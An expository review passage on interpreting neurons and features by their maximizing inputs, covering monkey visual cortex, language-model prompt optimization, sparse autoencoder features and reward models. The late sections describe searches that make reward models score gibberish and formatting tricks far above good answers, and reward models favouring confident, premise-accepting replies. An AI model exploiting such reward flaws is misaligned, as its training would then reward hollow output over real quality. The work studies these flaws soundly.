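Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo ran the loop on macaque monkeys in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis* (2019). They recorded from V4, an area that responds to curves, fragments of shapes and patches of colour. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?* describes the recordings, in which three monkeys saw 640 greyscale images of objects such as cars, chairs and faces, each placed at random on a natural background. The researchers modelled each recording site using AlexNet's internal activations, then used the model to optimize images.

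According to Science News' *An AI used art to control monkeys' brain cells*, these images excited 40 of 59 sites more strongly than any picture of a real object did, typically by 39%. They also worked better than patterns that researchers had designed by hand to excite such neurons. In a harder test, the images were meant to excite one site while keeping the others quiet, and they did this better than ordinary pictures at 25 of 33 sites.

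The images did not resemble natural objects, and the model was less accurate on them. MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test* (2019) reports about 54% accuracy on the synthetic images, compared with nearly 90% on natural ones. The experiment confirmed that many of the images had the intended effect and measured how much worse the model's predictions are for images unlike its training data.

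Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, used neurons' recorded responses to search for the images that excite them most, without a model of the neurons. They recorded from the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys, a later visual area where some neurons respond mainly to faces, bodies or places. A generator trained on photographs turned codes of 4,096 numbers into images. The researchers first showed a monkey 40 random grey textures. They kept the codes of the ten images that produced the strongest responses, made 30 new codes by mixing and mutating the old ones, and repeated this for up to 250 rounds.

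In 45 of 46 experiments on six monkeys, responses to the synthetic images rose significantly during the search. The strongest response to a synthetic image differed significantly from the strongest response to a natural one in 25 experiments, and was higher in 24 of those.

Some of the synthetic images contained recognizable parts, while others matched no familiar object. For one neuron, three searches each produced a brown shape topped by a smaller pink or brown region with dark spots. Among 2,550 natural images, this neuron responded best to monkeys, and five of its top ten images showed a monkey's head and torso. At another site, the synthetic image somewhat resembled an animal-care worker in a mask and gown, and photographs of that worker drew slightly stronger responses than the synthetic image did.

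People can see resemblances in vague shapes, so the researchers also tested whether a synthetic image predicts a neuron's responses to new photographs. They ranked photographs by their similarity to the synthetic image, measured with activations in a late layer of AlexNet, and picked the top ten, ten from the middle and ten from the bottom. The most similar photographs produced the strongest responses, though weaker ones than the synthetic images did. This is evidence that the synthetic images at least point to the right kind of photograph. The groups were too far apart in the ranking to show whether the images could also rank similar photographs correctly.

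### One neuron and two image generators

The generator in those experiments mostly produces patches of texture, and a different generator might have led to different images. Wang and Ponce (2026) tested this in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds across the visual hierarchy*. They ran two searches at once on the same neuron or small group of neurons, one with the texture generator and one with BigGAN, which makes realistic pictures of objects.

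At one inferotemporal site, the texture search ended with a brown curved surface, and the object search, which used BigGAN, ended with a bird-like animal on grass. Both images produced about the same firing rate, and the bird's neck had a similar curved edge. The comparison suggests that the site responds to the curve, whereas someone who saw only the BigGAN image might have concluded that it responds to birds.

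The object and texture generators worked about equally well across the inferotemporal sites. In V1, the texture search succeeded in all ten experiments and the object search succeeded in none, so a maximizing image of an object would have been a poor guide to what the neurons there encode.

The shared features are less clear on average than in the example. Wang and Ponce mapped which parts of the images best predicted each site's firing. The maps from the two generators had a median correlation of 0.13 for the same site and about 0 for different sites. The overlap is real but small, and some sites may respond to several unrelated things.

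### Tuning that rises and tuning that peaks

What a maximum means also depends on how a neuron's firing changes along each feature. In *A face feature space in the macaque temporal lobe* (2009), Freiwald, Tsao and Livingstone studied a patch of macaque cortex where nearly all cells respond to faces. They recorded from 272 cells while showing the monkeys cartoon faces. They independently varied 19 features of the faces, including the distance between the eyes, the size of the irises and the shape of the face, and gave each feature 11 values. A typical cell's firing depended on about three features.

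In 62% of the cases where a feature affected a cell, the cell fired most at one end of the feature's range. Some of these extremes don't occur in real faces. The eyes ranged from almost merged to touching the edges of the face, and the most extreme face shapes are not found in any living primate. Of the response curves that peaked at one end, two thirds had their minimum at the other, and these curves were nearly straight on average.

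Suppose a cell fires 10 times a second for the narrowest eye spacing in real faces, 20 times for the average and 30 times for the widest. If the firing rate keeps rising at this pace, a search that allows twice the deviation from average found in real faces will reach a maximum of 40 times a second, at a spacing no real face has. The maximizing face shows that wider spacing raises the response, but the limits of the search determine its exact spacing. A cell with peaked tuning might instead fire 30 times a second for average spacing and 10 times at both extremes. Its maximizing face would have average spacing, and widening the search would not change it.

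The rising cell's response is informative at every level, because 20 spikes a second indicates average spacing as clearly as 30 indicates wide spacing. Freiwald and colleagues therefore argue that a cell's best image describes the cell incompletely. The image doesn't separate the features the cell measures from parts of the face that only have to be present. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (2025) reaches a related conclusion for macaque V1 and V4, where the images that activate a neuron least show selectivity that its maximizing image doesn't show.

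Wang and Ponce suggest that rising and peaked tuning can be parts of the same curve. After each of 55 BigGAN searches, they changed the final image along several directions and measured the response. When the search had raised firing strongly, 52% of the directions with a clear effect gave a bell-shaped curve and 12% gave a steady rise or fall. After the other searches, these shares were 25% and 36%. A neuron with peaked tuning could therefore seem to have rising tuning if the researcher tested only one side of the peak.

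The method guarantees part of this result, because the response must fall in every direction from a true peak. The result also doesn't establish where the face cells' peaks lie. Many of the cells' responses were still rising at the most extreme cartoons, though they must eventually level off or fall because no cell can fire at an unlimited rate. *fMRI evidence that hyper-caricatured faces activate object-selective cortex* (2023) reports that extremely exaggerated faces also activate parts of the human brain that respond to objects.

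### Supernormal stimuli and peak shift

Biologists found similar effects in animal behaviour long before they could optimize images. A supernormal stimulus is an artificial object that produces a stronger response than the natural one. Newly hatched herring gulls beg for food by pecking at a parent's bill, which is yellow with a red spot. In experiments published in 1950, Niko Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck offered chicks various models and counted their pecks. A thin red rod with three white bands drew more pecks than a realistic model of a gull's head. The result shows that redness, thinness and strong contrast increase pecking, but someone who saw only the rod would probably not guess that the natural target is a gull.

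Peak shift is a related effect of learning to tell two stimuli apart. Hanson (1959), in *Effects of discrimination training on stimulus generalization*, rewarded pigeons for pecking at light with a wavelength of 550 nanometres. Some birds also learned that pecking at a nearby wavelength, such as 560, earned nothing. When Hanson tested the birds on a range of wavelengths, those without this extra training pecked most at 550, but those trained with 560 unrewarded pecked most at around 540, which is on the other side of 550 from the unrewarded wavelength.

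The psychologist Kenneth Spence had proposed an explanation for such shifts in 1937. Reward creates a tendency to respond that is strongest at the rewarded stimulus, and lack of reward creates a weaker tendency to hold back that is strongest at the unrewarded one. The animal's response is the difference. As an illustration, let both tendencies be bell curves with a standard deviation of 15 nanometres, and let the one at 560 be 80% as high as the one at 550:

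r(x) = exp(−(x − 550)²/450) − 0.8 · exp(−(x − 560)²/450)

The maximum of r is near 542. Learning a contrast can therefore move the maximum away from the rewarded example, much as the reweighted clam distribution overshot into caricature. Subtraction explains the direction of the shift but not the height of the new peak. The formula makes that peak less than half as high as the original one, whereas Hanson's birds pecked more at their shifted peak than the other birds did at 550.

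Pecking fell again at even shorter wavelengths, so the tuning was peaked, with its maximum shifted away from the rewarded colour. The birds pecked most at a colour close to the rewarded one, and the direction of the shift showed which way they had learned to discriminate.

### Images for a predicted face area

Bladon and Bent ran only the computer part of the loop. They used TRIBE v2, a model built at Meta that predicts fMRI signals at about 20,000 points on the cortex from the activations of a network trained on video. They searched for images that maximized the predicted response of the fusiform face area minus the average response elsewhere, with a small penalty on each image's overall energy. Without the subtraction, images tended to activate many areas.

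The resulting grey images had face-like parts, and the best scored about four times as high as the single face photograph. A line drawing of a face scored 0.04 and random noise scored −0.02. Allowing colour tripled the number of values the search could adjust but barely raised the predicted response, from 0.339 to 0.343. The face was still recognizable, but it had a pink and teal tint and was covered in fine texture.

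Bladon and Bent conclude that the texture raises the score because of quirks in the video network, so part of the colour image's score has little to do with faces. That is plausible, since the grey image scores nearly as high without the texture. But the two scores are not enough to determine how large that part is. Removing the texture from the colour image and measuring the predicted response again would give a more direct estimate.

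Other areas provide some evidence that the model has learned real features of the brain. Still images optimized for an area that responds to motion developed streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph. From V1 to V4, the patterns became larger and more complex, as neuroscientists would expect. The separation between neighbouring areas was imperfect, and the image optimized for V3 produced a higher predicted response in V4 (0.25) than in V3 (0.18).

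The study didn't scan anyone viewing the images, so the fourfold increase was measured in TRIBE v2, not in human brains. Accuracy fell on Bashivan and colleagues' synthetic images, so the real increase may be smaller. *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images or synthetically generated images* (2023) tested people, using a different brain model combined with BigGAN, and found that the images changed their brain responses. BigGAN keeps images realistic, so this was a milder test than showing people images from a search with no generator.

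## Features inside language models

A search for the image that maximizes an activation can brighten a pixel by a hundredth and check whether the activation rises. Text can't be changed in such small steps, because a language model reads it as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and no token lies a hundredth of the way from "dog" to "cat". Trying every prompt is also impossible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁵⁶ prompts of 12 tokens.

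A model converts each token into an embedding, whose numbers can change gradually, so some researchers ran gradient ascent on embeddings. But the optimized embeddings usually match no real token. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) note in *Fluent dreaming for language models* that replacing them with the nearest real tokens can result in a low activation.

### Evolutionary prompt optimization

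Thompson and colleagues' method, evolutionary prompt optimization (EPO), works with real tokens throughout and uses derivatives only to suggest replacements. Looking up a token's embedding is the same as multiplying the embedding table by a list that has a 1 for that token and a 0 for every other. Backpropagation gives a derivative for each entry in the list, which estimates how the result would change if that entry's token were used instead. The estimate is rough because swapping a token is a large change, so the program then runs the model on the candidates to measure their actual effects.

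A search for activation alone produces gibberish. EPO therefore subtracts a penalty, much as image searches do:

L(t) = f(t) − λ · H(t)

Here f(t) is the activation for prompt t, and H(t) is the prompt's cross-entropy, the average of −ln(p) over its tokens, where p is the probability a language model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. Fluent text has a low H(t).

The best value of λ differs from unit to unit, so EPO uses eight values at once, from 0.1 to 10. In each round it makes 32 variants of each of eight prompts, replacing one token per variant with one of the 512 tokens ranked highest by the derivatives at that position. It keeps the best of the 256 variants for each λ. Every 30 rounds it discards all but one prompt, which helps it escape local maxima. After 300 rounds, the prompts range from fluent to strongly activating.

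In one example, Thompson and colleagues searched for prompts after which Pythia-12B, an open model, predicts the token "dog". They maximized the pre-softmax score of "dog" minus the highest score of any other token, and banned prompts containing "dog" because the search otherwise tends to repeat the word. The table gives the perplexity, the exponential of H. An average 12-token passage of Pythia's training text has a perplexity of about 40.

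| Lead of "dog" | Perplexity | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| −1.58 | 72 | animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a |
| 0.97 | 91 | animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your |
| 3.24 | 208 | canine not running is shown by 1. >The |
| 3.59 | 341 | canine not running and shown by 1. >The |
| 4.57 | 6,718 | canine not running="{{ shown standing1. > The |
| 4.62 | 18,840 | canine reading Bh triv ('/ de\\> The |

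After the first prompt, the most likely token is about five times as probable as "dog". Changing "a" to "your" makes "dog" the most likely token. This change adds 2.55 to the lead and only 0.23 to H, so it increases the lead minus λH for any λ below about 11. Raising the lead from 3.59 to 4.57 adds 3.0 to H, so it increases the lead minus λH only if λ is below 0.33.

After the last prompt, "dog" is about 100 times as probable as any other token. "Canine" and a final "The" appear in all four of the highest-scoring prompts, and both make sense before "dog". The brackets and slashes raise the score a little more, but they don't show when the model ordinarily predicts "dog".

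### A neuron that responds to examples

Thompson and colleagues also ran EPO 60 times on one neuron in the tenth layer of Pythia-12B. The highest activation in each run varied from 2.4 to 10.2, so a single run could have missed most of the neuron's range. Above an activation of 5, nearly every prompt contained a phrase that introduces an example, such as "for example", "i.e." or the Spanish "ejemplo". The misspelling "exmaple" also activated the neuron, which a researcher would have to scan a lot of text to discover.

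Some of the strongest prompts combined several of these phrases, as in "ie example, if". Like the gull chick's striped rod, they exaggerate what the neuron responds to. At equal fluency, the optimized prompts reached activations 1 to 1.5 higher than any found in 500 million tokens of training text. Many unrelated prompts also activate the neuron, but at levels below 5. "Detects examples" therefore describes its strongest activations well but not the rest, which is why Thompson and colleagues warn that the top prompts can mislead.

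### The interpretability illusion

Researchers also look for the dataset examples that most activate a unit, as they do for image units, but the pattern in those examples can change with the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a Google model that turns a sentence into 768 numbers. The questions from the website Quora that most activated neuron 221 in its last layer asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date, and those from online novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase.

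Neuron 221 was not unusual, since the researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets. They also looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, with two annotators judging each set without knowing how its sentences had been chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, 82% of the sets that scored highest along a random direction in BERT's activations, and 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. A clear pattern among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that the neuron encodes it.

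Bolukbasi and colleagues trace most of the illusion to the geometry of BERT's activations. Similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest out in almost any direction tend to be neighbours and share a topic. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the topic furthest out differs between datasets. The annotators added some error too, since one found nearly three times as many patterns per direction as another.

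A test on sentences at all levels of activation gave a more reliable picture. The researchers divided each dataset into five groups by how strongly the sentences activated a neuron, then counted how often a given word appeared in each group. Within a single dataset, the count rose or fell steadily across the groups for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed such a trend in all four datasets. That is still far more than chance would produce across all four, so some neurons do track words consistently, but most trends were specific to one kind of text.

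### Sparse autoencoder features

No single example can summarize a unit that responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore study features from a sparse autoencoder instead. This second network takes the activations x of one layer and computes a much longer list of numbers:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Each fᵢ is the activation of one feature. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild x by adding up the features' directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its activation:

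x ≈ c + Σ fᵢ(x) · dᵢ

Training sets the weights wᵢ, the directions dᵢ and the constants bᵢ and c. It penalizes both the error in the rebuilt x and the total activation of the features, and the second penalty keeps most features at zero for any given token. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three such autoencoders on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million features. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token.

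Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, tried EPO and three other searches on 486 features of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. A simpler search with no fluency penalty beat EPO on 63% of the features. That search worked only on six independent prompts, while EPO divided its search between levels of fluency. The researchers' own method, which starts from likely continuations of text and keeps several groups of prompts separate, beat EPO on 79% of the features.

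Three people, including one of the researchers, then rated how clearly the prompts showed what each of 60 features detects. For the search without a fluency penalty, ratings rose with activation (a correlation of 0.65), and prompts that activated a feature more than any dataset example did were mostly interpretable. Adding a fluency penalty did not improve the ratings. With images, by contrast, an unrestricted search usually returns noise. But the raters saw each feature's top dataset examples, and a prompt earned the highest rating only if it clearly matched them. The ratings therefore show that optimized prompts tend to agree with the top dataset examples. They don't measure whether the prompts or the examples predict what activates a feature more weakly.

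### Strong and weak activations

A researcher can see what a feature does across its range by reading examples at every level of activation. Templeton and colleagues did this for four features of Claude 3 Sonnet. They had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations of each feature on a scale from 0 (the text is unrelated to the feature's description) to 3 (the description cleanly identifies the text).

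Strong activations all fitted the features' descriptions well, and weaker ones fitted less closely. One feature's strongest activations were almost all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while its weaker ones included references to other bridges, monuments and San Francisco landmarks. A feature for transport infrastructure activated strongly for trains, ferries and tunnels, and weakly for mechanical instructions about which holes to put parts through. The researchers had chosen these four features because they were easy to describe, so a typical feature may fit less well. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the same tendency in a news classifier, where one feature activates most strongly on text about nuclear weapons and more weakly on topics such as sending troops to Afghanistan.

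Templeton and colleagues suggest several causes. A feature's activation strength might represent the model's confidence that a concept is present, or how central an example is. Weak activations would then carry information, as the middle firing rates of face cells do. If instead the autoencoder separates features imperfectly, or the features interfere with one another, many weak activations would be noise. The description could also be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at low activation.

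They are not very worried, because the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most. But their own features for racism and slurs suggest more caution. The text that activates these features most is often a blunt racist screed, while weaker activations can correspond to subtler discrimination. Someone who knew only the top examples would not expect these features to respond to a politely worded insult.

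The opposite check, whether a feature activates on all the text that fits its description, was harder because such text is difficult to generate without bias. As a basic test, Templeton and colleagues used the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. The bridge feature had the highest average activation in every language they tried.

### Forcing a feature above its maximum

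A researcher can also set a feature's activation directly, without looking for text that produces it. If the feature's highest activation in the dataset is 6, the researcher can hold it at 60 by adding more of the feature's direction dᵢ to the layer's activations while the model generates text. Templeton and colleagues call this clamping.

Setting the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation made Claude 3 Sonnet describe itself as the bridge. Setting a feature for code errors to three times its maximum made the model produce an error message for correct code. At minus five times the maximum, the model ignored a real error and gave the output that correct code would have produced. When a feature for hatred and slurs was set to 20 times its maximum, the model alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it.

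These outputs match the descriptions, which the researchers based only on the text that activates each feature. This is evidence that the features affect the model's output as well as respond to its input. But no text in the dataset produces activations this high, so the experiments don't show how much a feature contributes at its usual strength. Templeton and colleagues make this point about the hatred feature, and note that its effect doesn't mean the model would produce racist text in normal use.

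### Descriptions written from extreme examples

An autoencoder can have millions of features, so researchers usually have a language model describe each one from example passages, then test whether the description predicts which new passages activate the feature. Methods differ in how they choose the examples. *FADE* (2025) draws them from the 1,000 passages with the highest activation, rather than only the very top, to avoid outliers. *DECODE* (2026) divides a feature's activating passages into four levels of strength and takes five from each. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in the descriptions' test scores to choices in the procedure.

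In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write text for any given direction in the activations of another model, Qwen3.6-27B. They rewarded it when the text's own activations pointed the same way. The texts are fluent, and a third model assigned them slightly higher probability than the ordinary passages whose activations they were written to match. When the model wrote eight texts for each of 512 sparse autoencoder features, the best text activated the feature 89% of the time. For about 30% of the features, it did so more strongly than any passage in 10 million tokens of ordinary text.

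These texts make a concept easier to identify. In one test, the researchers made a direction for each concept by taking the average activations of texts with the concept and subtracting the average for texts without it, the same difference of means that separated the two species of clam. A judge model choosing among ten concepts picked the right one 96% of the time when given eight optimized texts, and 61% of the time when given the eight best passages from ordinary text.

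The optimized texts were worse at showing how far a concept extends. Descriptions of features based on these texts matched only 38% of new passages that activated the feature, compared with 71% for descriptions based on ordinary passages. The first kind also matched fewer of the passages that did not activate the feature, so they were accurate but too narrow. De Schamphelaere and colleagues blame a lack of variety, since the eight optimized texts for a feature amounted to about 2.2 distinct ones, compared with 2.9 for ordinary passages. But choosing the texts for variety instead of how strongly they activated the feature did not close the gap, so this is probably not the whole explanation.

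## The responses a reward model scores highest

If the input that maximizes a feature is misleading, a researcher will describe the feature poorly. A misleading maximum matters more in a reward model, because developers train language models to produce the responses it scores highly.

### Learning from pairs of responses

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model already trained on a large body of text. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains that developers replace the model's last component, which scores every token in the vocabulary, with one that outputs a single number. That number is the reward r(x, y) for giving response y to prompt x.

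The usual link between these rewards and people's choices between two responses to the same prompt is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If the two answers about boiling an egg have rewards of 2.1 and 0.4, the gap is 1.7 and the predicted probability that people prefer the first is 85%. Training maximizes the probability of the choices people made. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that training pushes on each pair with strength 1 − σ(gap). This is 0.5 when the rewards are equal, 0.15 for the egg answers and less than 0.01 when the gap reaches 5, so training soon has almost no effect on pairs that the model already ranks correctly with confidence.

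The formula depends only on the gap between the two rewards, so rewards of 102.1 and 100.4 would also give 85%. *Poolwise* (2026) proves that adding a constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt, even a different constant for each prompt, changes neither the training loss nor the ranking of those responses. A reward of −7 therefore doesn't indicate a bad response, and training on pairs gives no basis for comparing responses to different prompts, such as an answer about eggs and a poem about the sea. Training on numerical ratings would determine the absolute level of the rewards as well as the gaps between them.

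Pairwise training also does little to constrain the rewards for responses that nobody compared, such as the single word "egg" or a line of computer code, just as a classifier's training does little to constrain its output on static. Those rewards depend on the network's original training and on what it learned from other comparisons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the reward "underdetermined outside the coverage of the data".

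### Every one-token answer

Searches over long texts can miss the true maximum. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* by limiting responses to a single token and scoring every possible token. They tested ten open reward models. Nine came from the top twenty of RewardBench, a public leaderboard, and the tenth was the best model with 2 billion parameters. All were built on Google's Gemma 2 or Meta's Llama 3, whose vocabularies contain about 256,000 and 128,000 tokens, respectively. The tokens include words and word fragments in many languages, pieces of code and emoji.

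The main prompt was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A form of the word "love" came first in eight models, "LIFE" in one, and "freedom" in another. The rest of the rankings differed much more, as three models from one developer show. The table leaves out slurs and repeated words.

| Language model it was built on | Highest-scoring tokens | Lowest-scoring tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | LOVE, felicity, sonder, Wonder, HOPE | raping, Hitler, murderers |
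| Llama 3.2, 3B | freedom, LOVE, LIFE, .life, CONNECTION | .assertFalse, homosexuals, jihadists |
| Llama 3, 8B | LOVE, an end-of-text marker, subjective, LIFE, EXISTS | raping, murdering, Hitler |

A writer coined "sonder" in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. The lowest-scoring tokens in the second model are a mix of code and words for people. In one of the largest models, the twenty lowest-scoring tokens included "airlines", "semesters" and "glanced".

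Scores from different models are not comparable, since the average token scored −30 in one and 17 in another. But all ten distributions were right-skewed, with most tokens scoring fairly low and a few much higher. Words with positive associations also tended to score higher than words with negative associations.

To compare the models with people, Christian and colleagues used EloEverything, a website where 12,515 users had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. They had each reward model score all 7,530 items as answers to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?" They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ was 0.29 between a model and the users, and 0.55 between two models. Ignoring ties, this means a model and the users put about 65% of pairs in the same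 order, and two models about 78%.

Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, one ranked "Sports bra" first, and another ranked the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* first. The users' favourite was "Universe", which had an average rank of 320 among the models. The users ranked "The Holocaust" last, but most models ranked it well above the bottom. Some disagreement between the users and the models was inevitable, because the users were not a representative sample, saw pictures, and answered a slightly different question ("Which do you rank higher?"). These differences don't explain why the models disagreed with one another.

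### Best, worst and neither

Changing "greatest" to "best" in the question barely affected the scores. Changing it to "worst" moved negative words up, but Christian and colleagues found that many tokens scored poorly on both questions and a few, including "Depends", "subjective", "disputed" and "Impossible", scored well on both. If the model simply placed every word on a scale from bad to good, the ranking should have roughly reversed. The reward therefore measures how suitable a word is as an answer, and a word can be suitable because it avoids taking a position.

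The models were also more sensitive to differences among positive words when the question was positive. Eight of the ten models showed this with "greatest" and nine with "best", but only five showed the matching sensitivity to negative words with "worst". Christian and colleagues compare this to human framing effects, in which people pay more attention to advantages when asked what to choose and to drawbacks when asked what to reject.

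Names for groups of people scored low as answers to both the "best" and "worst" questions. When the researchers added each token's two scores, the lowest totals in the small Gemma model included "Jews", "Africans", "Asians" and "gays", but also "whites" and "Germans". Low scores for "worst" are desirable, since high ones would reward a model for calling Jews the worst thing ever. Part of the pattern could come from the question, because a group of people is an odd answer to "best" too. But "homosexuals" had the second-lowest score of all tokens for "greatest" in the small Llama model, below nearly all of the thousands of code fragments and stray syllables that make equally little sense as answers.

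EloEverything users ranked "Black people" around 203rd, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average. Christian and colleagues suspect that training data mention such groups mostly in unsafe responses that people rejected, so the models learn to penalize the words themselves. They could not check this because developers document their training data poorly.

### Values and artefacts

People who judge a chatbot's responses rarely see a bare word with no punctuation, so some of these results may reflect how the models handle an unusual format. Christian and colleagues also searched slightly longer answers, using derivatives to guide token swaps, much like the prompt searches for language model features. For the small Gemma model, the highest-scoring single token, "LOVE", scored about 4.6. The best three-token answer they found was "LIFE" with an opening mark for bold type and a full stop, which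 scored 9.4, far above any single token. "LIFE" alone scored less than 3.9, so the punctuation and formatting added more than 5 points.

*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* reports similar effects in an older reward model. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its reward. A reader commented that such invented responses may only show that the model handles unfamiliar text badly, and that its judgements of ordinary responses could rest on better reasons. The same objection applies to one-word answers, and checking which findings also appear elsewhere is the way to address it.

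The broad ordering passes this check. Words for love and happiness score higher than words for violence in nearly every model, the order changes sensibly when the question changes, and longer searches also favoured love. Longer answers that avoided taking a position also scored highly, including one that called the question "subjective". These findings probably reflect preferences that also affect how the models score ordinary responses. The capital letters, the end-of-text marker and the fragments of code near the top look like artefacts, as does the exact order of words with nearly equal scores.

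Bias against social groups is harder to classify, because Christian and colleagues did not formally test it in longer answers. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) tested full-length responses for a related bias and found that reward models score responses in White Mainstream English higher than those in African American Language, even when the prompt is in African American Language. That bias concerns how a response is written, not whom it mentions, so the finding supports only the general point that such biases are not confined to single words.

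In a simple comparison, more frequent words scored higher in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". But common words also tend to be positive. Once the researchers accounted for this, only two models still preferred common words for "best" and five for "greatest", while the number for "worst" rose to eight. They suggest that this preference comes from the original language model, which learned to give common words high probability.

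There is stronger evidence that the original language model affects the choice between love and freedom. The small Gemma and Llama models in the table were trained on the same preference data, but the Gemma model favoured "love" and the Llama model favoured "freedom". In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison across all ten models with 54 versions of the question. They used a list of words that psychologists had sorted into agency (such as "success" and "ability") and communion (such as "family" and "friends"). For positive questions, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. For negative questions, the pattern reversed.

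They then trained new reward models from Gemma and Llama with identical data and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start and narrowed early in training, but with 77,000 comparisons it stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. Reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 or more comparisons. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons. So a researcher who finds "freedom" at the top of a ranking learns something about the reward model, but would be mistaken to attribute that ranking to the people whose choices trained it.

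The original language models show the same difference. Christian, Thompson and colleagues worked out what reward would turn Gemma's probabilities into Llama's. For each token, this reward is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of its two probabilities. At first, junk tokens that neither model would ever produce could get extreme values, because the ratio of two tiny probabilities can be huge. The researchers corrected for this by weighting each value by the token's average probability in the two models, which made the extremes informative. "Freedom" then came first and "Love" second from last, ahead of only a formatting mark.

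### High-scoring gibberish

When a search isn't limited to a few tokens, the highest-scoring response may be meaningless. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found gibberish that the top-ranked model on RewardBench 2 scored at 43.8 on average, compared with 17.5 for answers from GPT-5 and −3.4 for random gibberish.

The reward model gives random gibberish a low score, so it does not score all unfamiliar text highly. It usually scores nonsense below good answers, whereas the ReLU classifiers become confident about almost any image once its values are large enough. Failures are rare, but there are so many possible responses that they can still be numerous. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10⁵¹ strings of ten tokens. If only one in 10²⁰ of them outscored a good answer, about 10³¹ such strings would exist. Nobody would find one by testing random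 strings, but a search guided by the score could move towards one.

A reward model can therefore pass a test on random unfamiliar text and still have a meaningless maximum. The maximum also doesn't show how the model scores most unfamiliar text, because the search selects text with unusually high scores.

### Rubrics from ordinary choices

Another way to find out what a reward model has learned is to describe how it chooses between ordinary responses. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, present a method from OpenAI that searches for a rubric, a written list of grading criteria. A language model acts as a judge and follows the rubric to choose between two responses. The search looks for the rubric that brings the judge's choices closest to the reward model's:

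minimize over rubrics: E[ KL( P_reward(y₁ preferred to y₂), P_judge(y₁ preferred to y₂ given the rubric) ) ]

If the reward model gives the first response an 85% chance of being preferred and the judge gives it 60%, that pair adds about 0.15 nats to the average. Another language model writes candidate rubrics, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write ones that lead the judge to agree closely with the reward model. After each round, the program also revises that model's instructions based on what worked.

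Sodhi and colleagues applied this to two reward models. One had learned from the choices of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users, the other from those of experts who knew OpenAI's policies well. The rubric for the first put relevance and concrete results, such as code or lists, above accuracy. According to the same rubric, the model also appeared to favour a confident tone and to accept the user's premise without question. The rubric for the second favoured direct answers, short refusals and no invented details. The two groups had judged different prompts and responses, so the contrast doesn't come only from their preferences.

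In a separate test on web pages, the rubric gave visual layout more weight than working features. In one example, the reward model preferred a better-looking page with broken buttons. A search for the highest-scoring page might also have found an attractive layout, but it would not have shown that the model had learned from people's choices to favor appearance over function on ordinary pages.

A rubric is still an incomplete description. For the model trained on ordinary users' choices, rubrics agreed with about 76% of its choices on new pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The disagreements could come from criteria the rubric lacks, the judge's mistakes or nearly tied pairs. Rubrics trained directly on the users' choices reached only about 64%, perhaps because the reward model averages out some of the inconsistency in those choices.

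Agreement also doesn't prove that a criterion causes the reward. If confident responses in the data also tend to be longer, a rubric that mentions confidence may predict choices that depend on length. Changing one property at a time tests this more directly, and *RewardExplainer* (2026) includes a check of this kind. From 50 pairs of responses, it identified six possible biases in a reward model, including preferences for needless elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. Further training against such biases improved three reward models on tests of bias.

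Liu, Chen and colleagues report in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) that reward models often reverse a preference after a change that preserves the meaning, such as a paraphrase. They suspect the models rely on features that predict people's choices but that small changes easily disrupt, much like the faint patterns that image classifiers use. A plain-language rubric would probably miss these features, because a judge that understands both versions should treat them alike.

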